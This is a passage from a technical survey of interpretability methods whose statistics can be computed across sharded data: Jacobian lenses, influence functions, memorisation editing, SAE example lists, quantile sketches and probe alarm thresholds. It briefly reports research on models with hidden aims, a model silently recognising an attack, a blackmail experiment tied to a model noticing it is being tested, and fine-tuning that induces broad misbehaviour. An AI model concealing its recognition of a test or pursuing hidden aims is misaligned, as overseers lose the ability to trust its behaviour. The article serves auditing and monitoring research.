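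$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the mean activation just before the word would appear, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Up to scale and the small $\lambda$ term, this is the least-squares probe again. It read *blackmail* as a whole word where the Jacobian lens had only the fragment *black*.

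### Why gradients and covariances can disagree

The template lens rests on a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein. If the inputs $h$ to a smooth function $f$ follow a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Computing the average Jacobian on the left takes many backward passes. The right-hand side is the slope of a least-squares fit, which can be computed with forward passes alone. Yan and colleagues use the theorem to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer states.

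The average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ widely when the distribution is not Gaussian. Let $f(h) = h^3$. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If $h$ is instead $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the slope is 1, because $h^3 = h$ at both points. Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian. Yan and colleagues accept that there is a gap and derive a formula for it. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the error shrinks in layers closer to the output, which would help explain why the lens fails in early layers.

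Regression picks up whatever tends to accompany an activation, including conclusions the model has yet to compute, whereas the average Jacobian measures the effect of a small change to the activation itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which is fitted to outputs, tends to show the model's answer early and miss the intermediate steps. That comparison isn't a clean test of the theorem, because the tuned lens is trained to predict a different target.

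### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Ostrow and colleagues observe that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose that in half of all contexts a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and in the other half it does the reverse. Each Jacobian stretches one coordinate ten times as much as the other, but the average multiplies both by 5.5. The researchers computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open-weight models, on text ranging from Swahili Wikipedia to recipes, and found that the mean's pattern of strong and weak directions differed from those of the individual Jacobians.

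To explain what survives, they factor the lens's response to a unit direction $v$ into three parts:

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on later states. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is from one later token to the next, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both range from 0 to 1. A nudge that raises the chance of a word in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has a context coherence of zero, so the lens does not detect it, however large its effect is in each context.

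None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove with a two-dimensional example that the selected directions may explain almost none or almost all of the variance. One direction has a constant effect, and the effect of the other changes sign between contexts and from token to token, so the lens keeps only the first. The variance along each direction can take any value without changing any Jacobian. J-space's small share of the variance is therefore not evidence that the lens has failed or that it has found something important.

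The theory correctly predicted the order of directions in small transformers trained on artificial data, where the researchers could set each factor separately. In the four open-weight models, the lens's leading directions scored highest on all three factors, and the scores fell steadily down the ranking. That test covered one middle layer per model and used the singular vectors of the lens matrix, not the token vectors that make up J-space.

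The cancellation can be measured at little extra cost in communication. The total that the Local Interaction Basis uses, $\sum J^\top J$, squares each effect before adding, so opposite effects don't cancel. If shards send both $\sum J$ and $\sum J^\top J$, with $J$ averaged within each prompt, the analyst can compute

$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[J]\,v\|^2}{v^\top\, \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\, v}$$

for any direction $v$. This ratio is a close relative of context coherence. It is 1 if the effect is the same in every prompt and near 0 if averaging has wiped it out. For an auditor, the low values deserve attention, because a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances may well depend on directions whose effect changes with context.

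### How useful the lens is in an audit

In the public assessment *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, an outside researcher judges the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did, but less useful for confirming them. The reviewer expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, though nobody has yet measured how many.

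The case studies that most impressed the reviewer were the model with the hidden aim and one in which Claude Opus 4.5 recognised fabricated search results as an attack without saying so, because in both the lens led to an explanation that an investigator might not have thought of. The blackmail experiment was less convincing, because removing the vectors for words like *fake* may simply stop the model from writing those words, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will tend to continue differently. The reviewer still expects part of the effect to be real.

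The reviewer and two collaborators also rebuilt the lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts, skipping the first four tokens of each because of their high norms. They replicated the experiments on multilingual text and typing errors but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because the model was weaker or the replication contained mistakes. Building a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model from four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 chips. The reviewer expects the main difficulty with still larger models to be running a backward pass at all.

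## Sums in two passes: loss curvature and training-data influence

The Jacobian lens can suggest what a model is disposed to output, but not which training examples gave it that disposition. Training data attribution is the search for those examples. An auditor might use it to trace a model's bad medical advice to particular documents, and then recommend removing them. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but retraining once per example is impractical for a large model. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the effect of a deletion from the trained model, without retraining. They rely on statistics about the curvature of the loss, which can be added up across shards of the data, but the most widely used version takes two passes over the data.

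### The influence formula

At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all $N$ examples cancel, so no small change to the weights $\theta$ lowers the average loss. Deleting an example $z$ upsets this balance, and the weights shift until the curvature of the loss restores it. To first order the shift is $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $L(z)$ is the loss on $z$ and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Let $f$ be a measured behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The predicted effect of the deletion is then

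$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The score is large when the example and the behaviour both have large gradients on the same weights, especially in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the example can shift the weights further there.

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and that training has reached its minimum. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that neural networks may satisfy neither assumption and that $H$ may have no inverse. The usual remedy replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\lambda$ is a small damping constant that guarantees an inverse.

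### A sum too large to hold

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and treats the outputs as linear in the weights:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x J_x^\top H_x J_x.$$

Here $J_x$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $H_x$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Each term depends only on one example and the trained model, so $NG$ is an additive statistic.

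For the standard loss of a language model, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix. This is the average of $\nabla \log p(\hat y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(\hat y \mid x)^\top$, with each label $\hat y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the actual next token instead gives the empirical Fisher, which lacks some of the Fisher matrix's properties.

The full matrix $G$ doesn't grow with the dataset, but it is far too big to store or send. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that for a model with $p$ weights, the matrix has $p^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. A single 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so its block of $G$ has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, which take up over a petabyte at four bytes each.

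### K-FAC: one curvature matrix from two small ones

K-FAC replaces this block with two matrices of ordinary size. Consider a layer that computes $s = Wa$ from an incoming activation $a$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p(\hat y \mid x)$ with respect to $s$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$. The Fisher entry for the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is therefore

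$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j\, g_k a_l] = \mathbb{E}[a_j a_l\, g_i g_k] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]\;\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k].$$

In matrix form, this is $F_W \approx A \otimes B$, where $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, $B = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, and $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, the matrix of all products of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $B$. Together, the two factors have about $3.4 \times 10^7$ entries and take 134 megabytes. $A$ is the same activation second moment that PCA and the least-squares probe use, so one pass can compute it for all three.

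The approximation treats activations as independent of gradients. K-FAC also sets the curvature between different layers to zero.

K-FAC can get the curvature wrong even for a layer with a single weight. Suppose half of all tokens have $a = 1$ and $g = 3$, and the other half have $a = 3$ and $g = 1$. The true curvature is $\mathbb{E}[a^2g^2] = 9$. If half instead have $a = g = 1$ and the other half have $a = g = 3$, the true curvature is 41. K-FAC gives 25 in both cases, because it multiplies $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ by $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, and both are 5.

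### Why EK-FAC needs a second pass

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each one. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\alpha_j$, and let $u_i$ be those of $B$, with eigenvalues $\beta_i$. The eigenvectors of $A \otimes B$, written in the shape of the weight matrix, are the products $u_i v_j^\top$, with eigenvalues $\beta_i\alpha_j$. EK-FAC replaces these eigenvalues with

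$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(u_i^\top g)^2\,(v_j^\top a)^2\bigr],$$

whereas K-FAC in effect uses $\mathbb{E}[(u_i^\top g)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[(v_j^\top a)^2]$. The correction puts back the correlation between activations and gradients along each direction. In the one-weight example, it recovers 9 and 41.

Each $\Lambda_{ij}$ is an average of squared gradients, which shards can add up. But computing these terms requires $u_i$ and $v_j$, the eigenvectors of the pooled factors, which are available only after every shard has sent its first totals. The shards can't use their own eigenvectors instead, because the entry $(i,j)$ would then refer to a different direction in each shard. A single pass that worked for any basis would require each shard to store $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l\, g_i g_k]$ for all four indices, which is the exact Fisher block. The second pass needs only one number per weight, about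 $1.7 \times 10^7$ for the example layer.

The parties could save a pass by agreeing beforehand on a basis computed from a small public sample. The corrected eigenvalues would then be a one-pass sum, and they would minimise the squared error of the reconstructed matrix for that basis. The accuracy would depend on how well the sample represents the rest of the data.

When several parties share the work and each example is a whole document, a shard has to sum the gradient over all of the document's tokens before squaring it. Splitting a document between shards therefore causes the same difficulty as splitting one user's advertising clicks.

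The other detail is randomness, since implementations usually draw only one label per input from the model's predictions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated EK-FAC runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because of these sampled labels. If each party set its random seed by hashing the document, an auditor could repeat the calculation with the same labels.

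### Fitting, scoring and ranking

After estimating the curvature $G$, the analyst scores the training examples. Because $G$ is symmetric, the analyst can apply the inverse of $G + \lambda I$ once, to the gradient of the behaviour, instead of once per training example. This gives $r = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, and the score of example $z$ is the inner product $r^\top \nabla L(z)$. With EK-FAC, the analyst computes $r$ by rotating $\nabla f$ into the eigenvector coordinates, dividing each entry by $\Lambda_{ij} + \lambda$ and rotating back.

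| Stage | What each shard receives | What each shard computes | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting, first pass | The trained model | Totals of $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ for each layer | Addition, then eigenvectors as a finishing step |
| Fitting, second pass | The eigenvectors | A total of squared gradients for each weight | Addition |
| Scoring | The vector $r$ | One score per training example | No combination needed |
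| Ranking | The length of the list | Its own highest-scoring examples | Merging of lists |

EK-FAC is fitted once, and the result can be reused for every later query. For Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues fitted it on a subset of a million data points from the training corpus, and the saved results took up 41 GiB. Scoring takes a backward pass over every candidate example, and it must be repeated for each new behaviour unless the shards' gradients, each as large as the model, have been stored.

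*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied this procedure to language models with billions of weights. It found that in small models the most influential texts mainly shared words with the query, while in larger models the similarities were more abstract.

A later paper, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), changes the query and keeps the rest of the procedure. It replaces the gradient of a particular answer with the gradient of $v^\top a$, the activation along a concept direction $v$, which can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The aim is to find texts that teach the concept rather than texts that merely share words with one prompt.

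Concept Influence was tested on fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmful in some narrow way, such as containing insecure code. Training on such examples can make a model behave badly in general. The examples were ranked with each method, and the model was retrained without the top-ranked ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence reduced the model's "evil" score more than the other methods tested on all four datasets.

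Scoring 1,000 examples with Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about as long as with ordinary influence functions. A much simpler filter, the inner product of $v$ with the example's own activation, needs no gradients or curvature passes. It took 57 seconds and did about as well as influence functions in many settings. Kowal and colleagues derive the filter from Concept Influence by replacing the curvature and then the Jacobians with identity matrices, and finally ignoring what the model would have written itself.

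### Better inverses, at the price of more rounds

EK-FAC's structural errors don't shrink with more data, because its assumptions stay wrong however well one estimates the factors. An alternative is to avoid storing $G$ and work only with products $Gv$. Each product is a sum over examples and has one entry per weight, so shards can compute it together, much as in the power method for eigenvectors. Repeating

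$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \eta\bigl[(G + \lambda I)v_k - \nabla f\bigr]$$

with a small enough step size $\eta$ leads to the exact $r$. This can take thousands of rounds, since progress is slow in directions of low curvature.

ASTRA, Wang and colleagues' algorithm, multiplies the bracket by the inverse of the EK-FAC matrix. If it starts from zero with a full step and the same damping, the first round gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later rounds correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 rounds. In addition to EK-FAC's two sums over the data, it needs a new, long series of repeated sums for every query.

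The correction matters because the formula divides by curvature, so the flattest directions get the most weight. When Wang and colleagues restricted the calculation to high-curvature directions, its predictions of retraining became clearly worse. Stopping the plain iteration after $K$ rounds worsens the predictions in a similar way, because it acts like extra damping of about $1/(\eta K)$.

### Influence adds up, but do the effects?

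The vector $r$ is the same for every training example, so the predicted effect of deleting a group $S$ is the sum of the individual predictions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z \in S} r^\top \nabla L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\, r^\top \sum_{z \in S} \nabla L(z).$$

Because influence scores add, a party that holds the whole group can report the group's influence without revealing any individual score. But this additivity comes from the first-order approximation, and the real effects of deleting documents may not add up. If two documents state the same rare fact, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both removes the fact.

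Even in a very simple model, the effect of deleting several points can differ from the sum of their predicted effects. Fitting a single number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 by least squares gives the mean, 3. The formula predicts that deleting 3 has no effect and deleting 6 lowers the result by 0.75, so deleting both should lower it by 0.75. The mean actually falls to 1.5, which is twice the predicted drop. In this model, deleting $k$ of $N$ points has $N/(N-k)$ times the predicted effect, so the formula still ranks groups of equal size correctly.

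The standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), measures only this ranking. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of equal or similar size, measure the behaviour each time, and compute the rank correlation between those measurements and the summed scores for each subset. Even a perfect LDS of 1 would not show that the predicted sizes are right. Wang and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the data, and 100 queries per setting. For GPT-2, they had to fine-tune 1,000 models to get the true outcomes.

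ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. On a convolutional image classifier, ASTRA reached 0.6 with averaging, while EK-FAC reached 0.25. So part of the gap between summed influence and retraining came from poor inverses, but a large part remains after fixing them.

Kreer and colleagues try to avoid the inverse altogether. They add noise to training steps to sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, and define the influence of $z$ as

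$$\mathrm{BIF}(z, f) = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(L(z),\, f\bigr),$$

where the covariance runs over the sampled weights and not over the data. The sign is the reverse of the one above, because this score describes giving $z$ more weight. Sampling is a case of repeated sums, since every step needs a gradient and produces new shared weights. A shard then records the losses of its own examples at each sample. Covariances with a sum are sums of covariances, so this version of influence is also additive over training examples.

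For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, mostly because it has no fitting stage. EK-FAC was about five times faster on a small image classifier, and the time spent fitting it becomes worthwhile when there are many queries.

The Bayesian method matched EK-FAC's LDS on the image classifier, but both methods' scores varied substantially across repetitions of the whole experiment with different seeds. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million weights, the Bayesian method scored 0.110, EK-FAC scored 0.221, and the plain inner product of gradients, which uses no curvature, scored 0.198. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer EK-FAC over the inner product, which takes much less compute. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure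 or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

### Removing the most influential examples

An auditor would remove selected examples rather than a random half of the dataset. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested such targeted removal during pretraining. They measured the influence of training data on individual model components, chiefly induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", these heads raise the probability of "B". The method computes gradients and curvature using only the weights of the component being studied.

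Four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights were retrained through the period when the heads form. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form faster. Removing the same number of random samples had a negligible effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX.

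Among samples with positive scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. Yet the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential samples. They strengthened noticeably even when the researchers ignored the gradients of a random 95% of samples. The scores identified samples that affected how quickly the heads strengthened, but many other samples could produce the same mechanism, and a sum of local effects can't capture this redundancy.

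The same three researchers and a colleague found much weaker effects in fine-tuning (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting*). They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted 2.5% of the examples or doubled their weight, and retrained four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The results were unstable, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted, and not reliably better than those from making the same changes to random examples.

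An experiment on refusing harmful requests gave a similar result. After ordinary fine-tuning, OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a refusal test. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that should have weakened refusal raised it to 0.863. These differences are small and may be noise, but even then the influence scores offered no useful control at this scale.

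Rewriting the answers in the selected examples had a much larger effect. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with answers that opposed refusal, the HarmBench score fell to 0.416 for the examples ranked most helpful, compared with 0.631 for random ones, so the ranking did identify examples that matter to the behaviour. But rewriting an example changes its gradient, so this result isn't evidence for the additive prediction, which concerns only the weight given to the original example. An auditor could reasonably use influence scores to choose which documents to read, but the evidence is too weak to certify that deleting those documents would remove a behaviour.

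### Memorisation in the curvature spectrum

Curvature totals are also useful without any query. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, 2025) uses them to separate weights used to recite training text from weights used more generally. The researchers collected the two K-FAC factors for OLMo-2 7B over about 20 million tokens. They ranked the directions $u_i v_j^\top$ by $\beta_i\alpha_j$, and in three late layers they removed the flattest directions from two of the MLP's weight matrices, keeping those that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. They needed only one pass to collect the statistics because they used K-FAC's own eigenvalues.

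Memorisation can appear in directions where the average loss is flat, even though earlier work found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved. Each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, so averaging over the data dilutes its curvature. Fisher terms are squares and cannot cancel, but a direction that matters to one example in a million keeps only a millionth of that example's curvature in the average. Directions that many examples share remain curved.

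The model could complete 99.9% of a test set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For memorised historical quotations, the rate fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% under a competing method that learns from examples of memorised text.

The edit affected other abilities to different degrees. The edited model kept 95 to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74 to 86% on recalling facts, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote the same correct steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

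Merullo and colleagues also tested a baseline that used no data, in which they removed the smallest singular components of the weight matrices. It did nearly as well, and left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations at a slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on a smaller language model's quotations and on image classifiers. It also relied on some labels, because the researchers used known memorised sequences to choose which layers to edit.

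### Factorising gradients example by example

All the curvature methods above add up the Fisher matrices of the examples and then analyse the total. NPEFF (non-negative per-example Fisher factorization), which Matena and Raffel introduced in 2023, looks for structure among the individual matrices instead. It approximates each one as

$$F_x \approx \sum_k w_{xk} P_k, \qquad w_{xk} \ge 0,$$

where the components $P_k$ are common to all examples and the weights $w_{xk}$ indicate how strongly example $x$ uses each component. The aim is for each component to match a processing strategy that several examples share.

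The total Fisher matrix doesn't determine the natural components. Suppose a model has two weights. The two examples in one dataset have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and those in another have $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both totals are the identity matrix, but the natural components differ. The shards could still fit the components through repeated sums, with the components as the shared state. K-means clustering of the gradients would work the same way, with the cluster centres as the shared state.

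## Summaries that merge without adding: rankings, thresholds and comparisons

Some common interpretability outputs depend on how values rank across the whole dataset. Researchers interpret an SAE latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and they turn a probe into an alarm by choosing a cut-off score. Sums of bounded size generally don't preserve these rankings, but researchers can still compute many of these outputs in one pass over sharded data if they combine the shards' summaries by a rule other than addition.

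### Top activating examples

If each shard lists its $k$ strongest examples for a latent, merging the lists gives the exact top $k$ for the whole dataset, because any example missing from its shard's list has at least $k$ stronger ones in that shard alone. Extra processing can make the merge inexact. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) ranks stored examples by their peak activation, removes repeated snippets and keeps up to 12. The merge stays exact if each shard removes repeats before it shortens its list. A shard that shortens first might keep 12 copies of one sentence and lose the examples that should have replaced the repeats.

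*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) combines the five strongest contexts with five random ones, because the strongest are often so similar that they bias the explanation towards their shared wording. The random sample can also be merged across shards. Each shard hashes every context's document identifier and position to get a pseudo-random number, and keeps the ten contexts with the lowest numbers. Merging these lists gives the ten lowest overall, and at least five of them remain after the analyst drops any that are also among the five strongest.

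A short list can still misrepresent a latent. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the 45 stored examples for one latent mostly featured the word "the". A scan of the model's whole vocabulary found 22 tokens that activated the latent but appeared in none of the examples. These tokens, together with related words in several languages, suggested that the latent responds to expressions of location. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) draws examples from all ten deciles of a latent's activations instead of relying on the extremes. Sampling this way across shards requires the decile boundaries, which top-$k$ lists do not contain.

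The shards send raw text, so the method is not private even though its results merge easily. The snippets in *SAEVerbalizer* come from conversational data and contain the peak token and up to 18 tokens on either side. With 100 shards, the centre would receive up to 1,200 snippets to produce a list of 12. The shards could instead send only the activation values first, then the text of the 12 selected snippets, but the centre would still receive 12 passages that people wrote.

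### Why thresholds do not follow from the shards' answers

The shards $\{1,2,9\}$ and $\{3,4,5\}$ have medians 2 and 4, and their joint median is 3.5. Replacing the first shard with $\{2,2,2\}$ leaves its median at 2 but changes the joint median to 2.5, so no formula can compute the joint median from only the two medians and the two counts.

A probe's alarm threshold has the same problem. To get false alarms on 5% of harmless inputs, an operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on those inputs, but the 95th percentile of the pooled scores can't be calculated from the shards' 95th percentiles alone.

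A small shard may have too few cases to support any threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many independent harmless cases an operator needs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The most cautious threshold is the highest score among the $m$ cases. It is too low only if all $m$ scores fall below the true 95th percentile, which has probability $0.95^m$. The operator needs at least 59 cases, the smallest $m$ for which this probability is below 5%. For the same reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no detection rate at 1% false positives for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives.

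Three shards with 20 harmless cases each therefore can't certify a threshold separately, but they can together, by using the largest of their three maximum scores. With more data, the threshold can be lower. For one of Gao's datasets, with 372 harmless cases, the threshold was the 12th-highest score, which shards could find by merging their top 12 scores. The certificate holds only if the pooled cases resemble those in deployment. In a test on tool-using agents, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7 to 20%.

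These lists grow with the data. For a billion harmless tokens, the top 5% contains 50 million scores, so the shards need a smaller summary that gives approximate percentiles.

### The formal definition of mergeability

The requirement of Agarwal and colleagues that a merge preserve the error guarantee and the size limit can be written as

$$\mathcal{A}\bigl(S(D_1,\varepsilon),\, S(D_2,\varepsilon)\bigr) = S(D_1 \uplus D_2,\, \varepsilon),$$

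where $\mathcal{A}$ is the merging algorithm, $S(D, \varepsilon)$ is any valid summary of $D$ with error $\varepsilon$, and $\uplus$ is a union that keeps repeated items. The size limit may depend on the number of items. Because the output is itself a valid summary, it can go into further merges. A randomised method must give a valid summary with at least constant probability after any number of merges. If $D_2$ is a single item, the definition describes a summary that a machine updates as it reads a stream. Mergeability is therefore at least as demanding as working on a stream.

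Phillips (2016), in *Coresets and Sketches*, contrasts this with a weaker scheme, also used for coresets (small subsets that stand in for the full data). Each round of that scheme joins pairs of summaries and shrinks the results, and the shrinking adds error. Merging 1,024 shards this way adds error in each of ten rounds. Some familiar summaries can't be merged accurately. An equi-depth histogram, for example, stores the boundaries that divide the data into groups of equal size. Gan, Ding and colleagues (2018) explain in *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* that two overlapping groups can't be combined accurately without more data.

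### How a quantile sketch works

The standard mergeable summary for percentiles is the KLL sketch, named after Karnin, Lang and Liberty. *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability* (Domes and Veselý, 2026) describes it as a stack of buffers. New values enter the lowest buffer. When a buffer is full, the algorithm sorts it, discards either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values with equal probability, and moves the rest up one level. A value at level $h$ has weight $2^h$ because it stands for that many original values. To estimate how many original values are at most $y$, the analyst adds the weights of the stored values that are at most $y$.

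Suppose a full buffer holds the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The algorithm compacts it by keeping either 1, 3 and 5, or 2, 4 and 9, each with weight 2. Both outcomes give the correct count of values that are at most 4, which is four. Three values are at most 3, but the estimate is 4 if the algorithm keeps the first set and 2 if it keeps the second. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they largely cancel over many compactions. To merge two sketches, the algorithm pools their buffers level by level and compacts any that overflow.

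For $N$ values, the sketch estimates any given rank to within $\varepsilon N$ with high probability. It stores on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ values, however large $N$ is, which is the best possible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a reported 99th percentile lies between the true 98.9th and 99.1st percentiles.

A rank error of 0.1% is too coarse for rare alarms. If the operator wants false alarms on 0.1% of inputs, the actual rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. A relative-error sketch instead limits the error to a fraction of the distance from the end of the ranking. It stores the most extreme values exactly and compacts more heavily further from the end. With a relative error of 1%, the actual rate would be between 0.099% and 0.101%.

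Merging is harder to guarantee here. ReqSketch, from *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (2020), allows merges in any order without advance knowledge of $N$, and it stores on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}\log^{1.5}(\varepsilon N)$ values. Any sketch needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(\varepsilon N)$. A 2025 algorithm came close to this limit but has no merge operation. Domes and Veselý (2025), in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors*, simplified the proof that merging is safe and nearly reached the limit when the merged sketches cover similar amounts of data. For merges in any order, their 2026 sketch comes within a factor of about $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log\log(\varepsilon N)$ of the limit.

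Ignoring constants, that factor is about 11 for a billion values and 1% error, compared with about 5 for ReqSketch. The better bound is therefore of little use for datasets of this size. The early experiments are more relevant. When Domes and Veselý merged sketches of similar size, theirs had about half the error of ReqSketch.

Many practitioners use another summary, t-digest, which is usually accurate but has no worst-case guarantee. Its error can be almost arbitrarily large on data constructed to defeat it, which is a concern if the party under audit chooses the data.

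The moments sketch of Gan and colleagues is nearly additive. It stores a count, the sums of several powers of the values and of their logarithms, and the minimum and maximum. The analyst finds the least informative distribution consistent with these and reads percentiles from it. Each sketch takes under 200 bytes, so a million latents would need at most 200 megabytes. Its rank error was at most 1% on continuous real-world data. It is less accurate when many values are equal, and SAE latents are zero on most tokens, so shards should count the zeros separately and sketch only the positive activations.

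### The area under the ROC curve

A probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting one half. It depends on every pair of a positive and a negative, including pairs split across shards. Suppose one shard has a positive at 0.9 and a negative at 0.8, and another has a positive at 0.3 and a negative at 0.2. Each shard's AUC is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75, because the positive at 0.3 scores below the negative at 0.8.

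The comparison becomes additive if the shards agree on fixed score bins. Let $P_b$ and $N_b$ be the total numbers of positives and negatives in bin $b$, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ the totals over all bins. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{n^+ n^-}\sum_b P_b\Bigl(\sum_{c<b} N_c + \tfrac{1}{2}N_b\Bigr).$$

Only pairs in the same bin can be miscounted, each by at most one half, so the error is at most $\sum_b P_b N_b / (2n^+n^-)$, which the analyst can compute from the same counts. With four equal bins, the example gives 0.625 with a maximum error of 0.125, and with ten bins it gives exactly 0.75.

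Xu and Cormode (2025), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, use summed histograms to estimate the whole ROC curve, which gives the detection rate at every false-alarm rate. The summed histogram doesn't depend on how the data is divided, but averaging the curves from each shard doesn't generally recover the global curve. Each histogram in their setup has about 8,000 counts and takes up 32 kilobytes. They prove that the area between the true and estimated curves shrinks in proportion to $1/Q$, where $Q$ is the number of percentiles extracted. The proof assumes that scores aren't concentrated at a few values, but the method also worked well on data that violated this assumption.

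The guarantee is weaker for precision, the share of alarms that are correct, when positives are rare. The error bound then grows in proportion to the number of negatives per positive, so an auditor looking for rare dangerous behaviour needs finer bins.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. One of Gao's monitors, which combined activations with text features, had an AUC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of high-stakes inputs when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

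### Similarity between representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models, or two layers, represent the same $n$ examples. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activations of those examples in the two models. The $n \times n$ matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the inner product of every pair of examples in the first model, and linear CKA compares it with $YY^\top$:

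$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}.$$

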